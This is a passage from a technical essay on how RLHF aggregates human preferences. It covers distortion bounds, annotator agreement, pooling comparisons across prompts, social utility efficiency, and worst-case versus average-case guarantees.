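Agreement between annotators is easier to measure, but much harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors whose comparisons trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they all had the same utilities and every pair was equally difficult, each would have picked the better response 84% of the time, so β multiplied by the gap would be 1.65. The value of D* then depends on the assumed gap:

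| Gap between the two responses | β | D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 3.31 |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 8.26 |

The same 73% would result if nobody made mistakes and 84% of contractors preferred one response in every pair. β would be infinite, and no finite bound would apply. Agreement rates therefore can't establish that D* is small. Asking the same people about the same pairs again would help separate noise from disagreement, unless they just remembered their first answers, but the size of the gaps would still depend on convention.

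### One prompt or many?

The main theorems cover a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. Gölz and colleagues justify treating prompts one at a time by assuming that the model can give the best distribution of responses to each prompt independently of the others. Under this assumption, a method that keeps at least 1/D* of the best welfare on every prompt also keeps at least 1/D* of it on average.

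In real data, however, most pairs have only one comparison. That is not enough to estimate a win rate, so the reward model has to pool information across prompts.

Pooling comparisons across prompts can cause distortion even when all users agree. Suppose that on 81.3% of prompts everyone prefers a brief answer to a cautious one by 0.1, and on the other 18.7% everyone prefers the cautious answer by 1. With separate data for each prompt, RLHF would rank the answers correctly every time. But if the reward model's features capture only the style of an answer and not the kind of prompt, the prompts are pooled, and at β = 4.6 each style wins half the comparisons. These are the proportions of the coin-toss population, with prompts in place of users. Always being cautious would give 2.3 times as much welfare as always being brief, but the pooled comparisons don't show this difference.

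Better features would solve this by letting the reward model learn when caution matters, but they would not put different subjects on a common scale. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that when annotators compare answers only within a domain, such as code, the data provide no basis for comparing utility between domains. This matters when all prompts share one KL penalty, because training then changes the model most where fitted reward gaps are large. If coding annotators are more consistent than others, coding prompts have larger fitted gaps, whether or not users care more about code.

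Gölz and colleagues list generalisation across prompts as an open question. For now, a distortion guarantee of 2.34 applies only to how a method aggregates preferences, and a trained model's distortion could be higher.

### Worst case or average case?

Distortion describes the least favourable population, which may be rare. Researchers who simulate elections usually report averages instead. Social utility efficiency, which goes back to work by Robert Weber in the 1970s, measures how much of the possible improvement over a random winner a voting rule achieves:

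(average welfare of the winner − average welfare of a random choice) / (average welfare of the best − average welfare of a random choice)

Efficiency is 100% for a rule that always picks the best alternative and 0% for one that does only as well as a random choice. It doesn't change if a constant is added to all utilities or if they are all multiplied by the same positive constant. A rule can also have low efficiency when the ratio of the best possible welfare to its own is close to 1. In the cycle of three responses, NLHF's lottery had a welfare of 0.50 and the best response had 0.55, a ratio of only 1.10. But a random choice also has a welfare of 0.50, so the lottery's efficiency in that population is about 0%, while RLHF, which picked the best response, scores 100%.

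In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods by a similar measure, using simulations where voters prefer candidates close to them. Borda and methods that elect Condorcet winners did best, and plurality did much worse. This ranking matches the one under noisy choice and contradicts the classical worst-case ranking.

The average loss, however, can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of populations. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, draw every voter's value for every alternative independently from the same distribution. If that distribution is uniform, even choosing an alternative at random loses at most a factor of 2. But suppose each value is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, where n is the number of voters and m is the number of alternatives. On average, only one voter then values any alternative, and the rest rank the alternatives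 at random. The best alternative has an expected total value of at least 0.63, while the choice made by any rule based on rankings has an expected total value of at most 4/m. With 100 alternatives and enough voters, the loss is at least a factor of 15.

The noisy-choice model already lies between the two approaches. Alipour and Goyal compare it to smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the worst input and random noise then perturbs it. In the noisy-choice model, the adversary picks the utilities, and the noise affects only how people rank or compare the options.

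A worst-case guarantee is most useful when a developer has no reliable distribution to average over. Comparisons don't show how unequal the stakes are, and a model's users may differ from its annotators or change after release. The guarantee also protects against repeated losses to the same people. If a method fails whenever a small group has much more at stake than everyone else, a good average across prompts doesn't make up for that group's losses.

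Developers know the win rates, though, so they don't have to consider every possible population. With β = 4.6 and utilities between 0 and 1, a response that wins more than 62% of its comparisons with another must have higher welfare. This threshold comes from a population where 73% of users prefer the winner by 0.365 and 27% prefer the loser by 1, so the two responses have equal welfare. At β = 10, the threshold is 74%. With a smaller majority, either response could be better. The thresholds depend only on utility gaps, so it doesn't matter where zero is, but users' utilities must be on a common scale and the noise model must be right.
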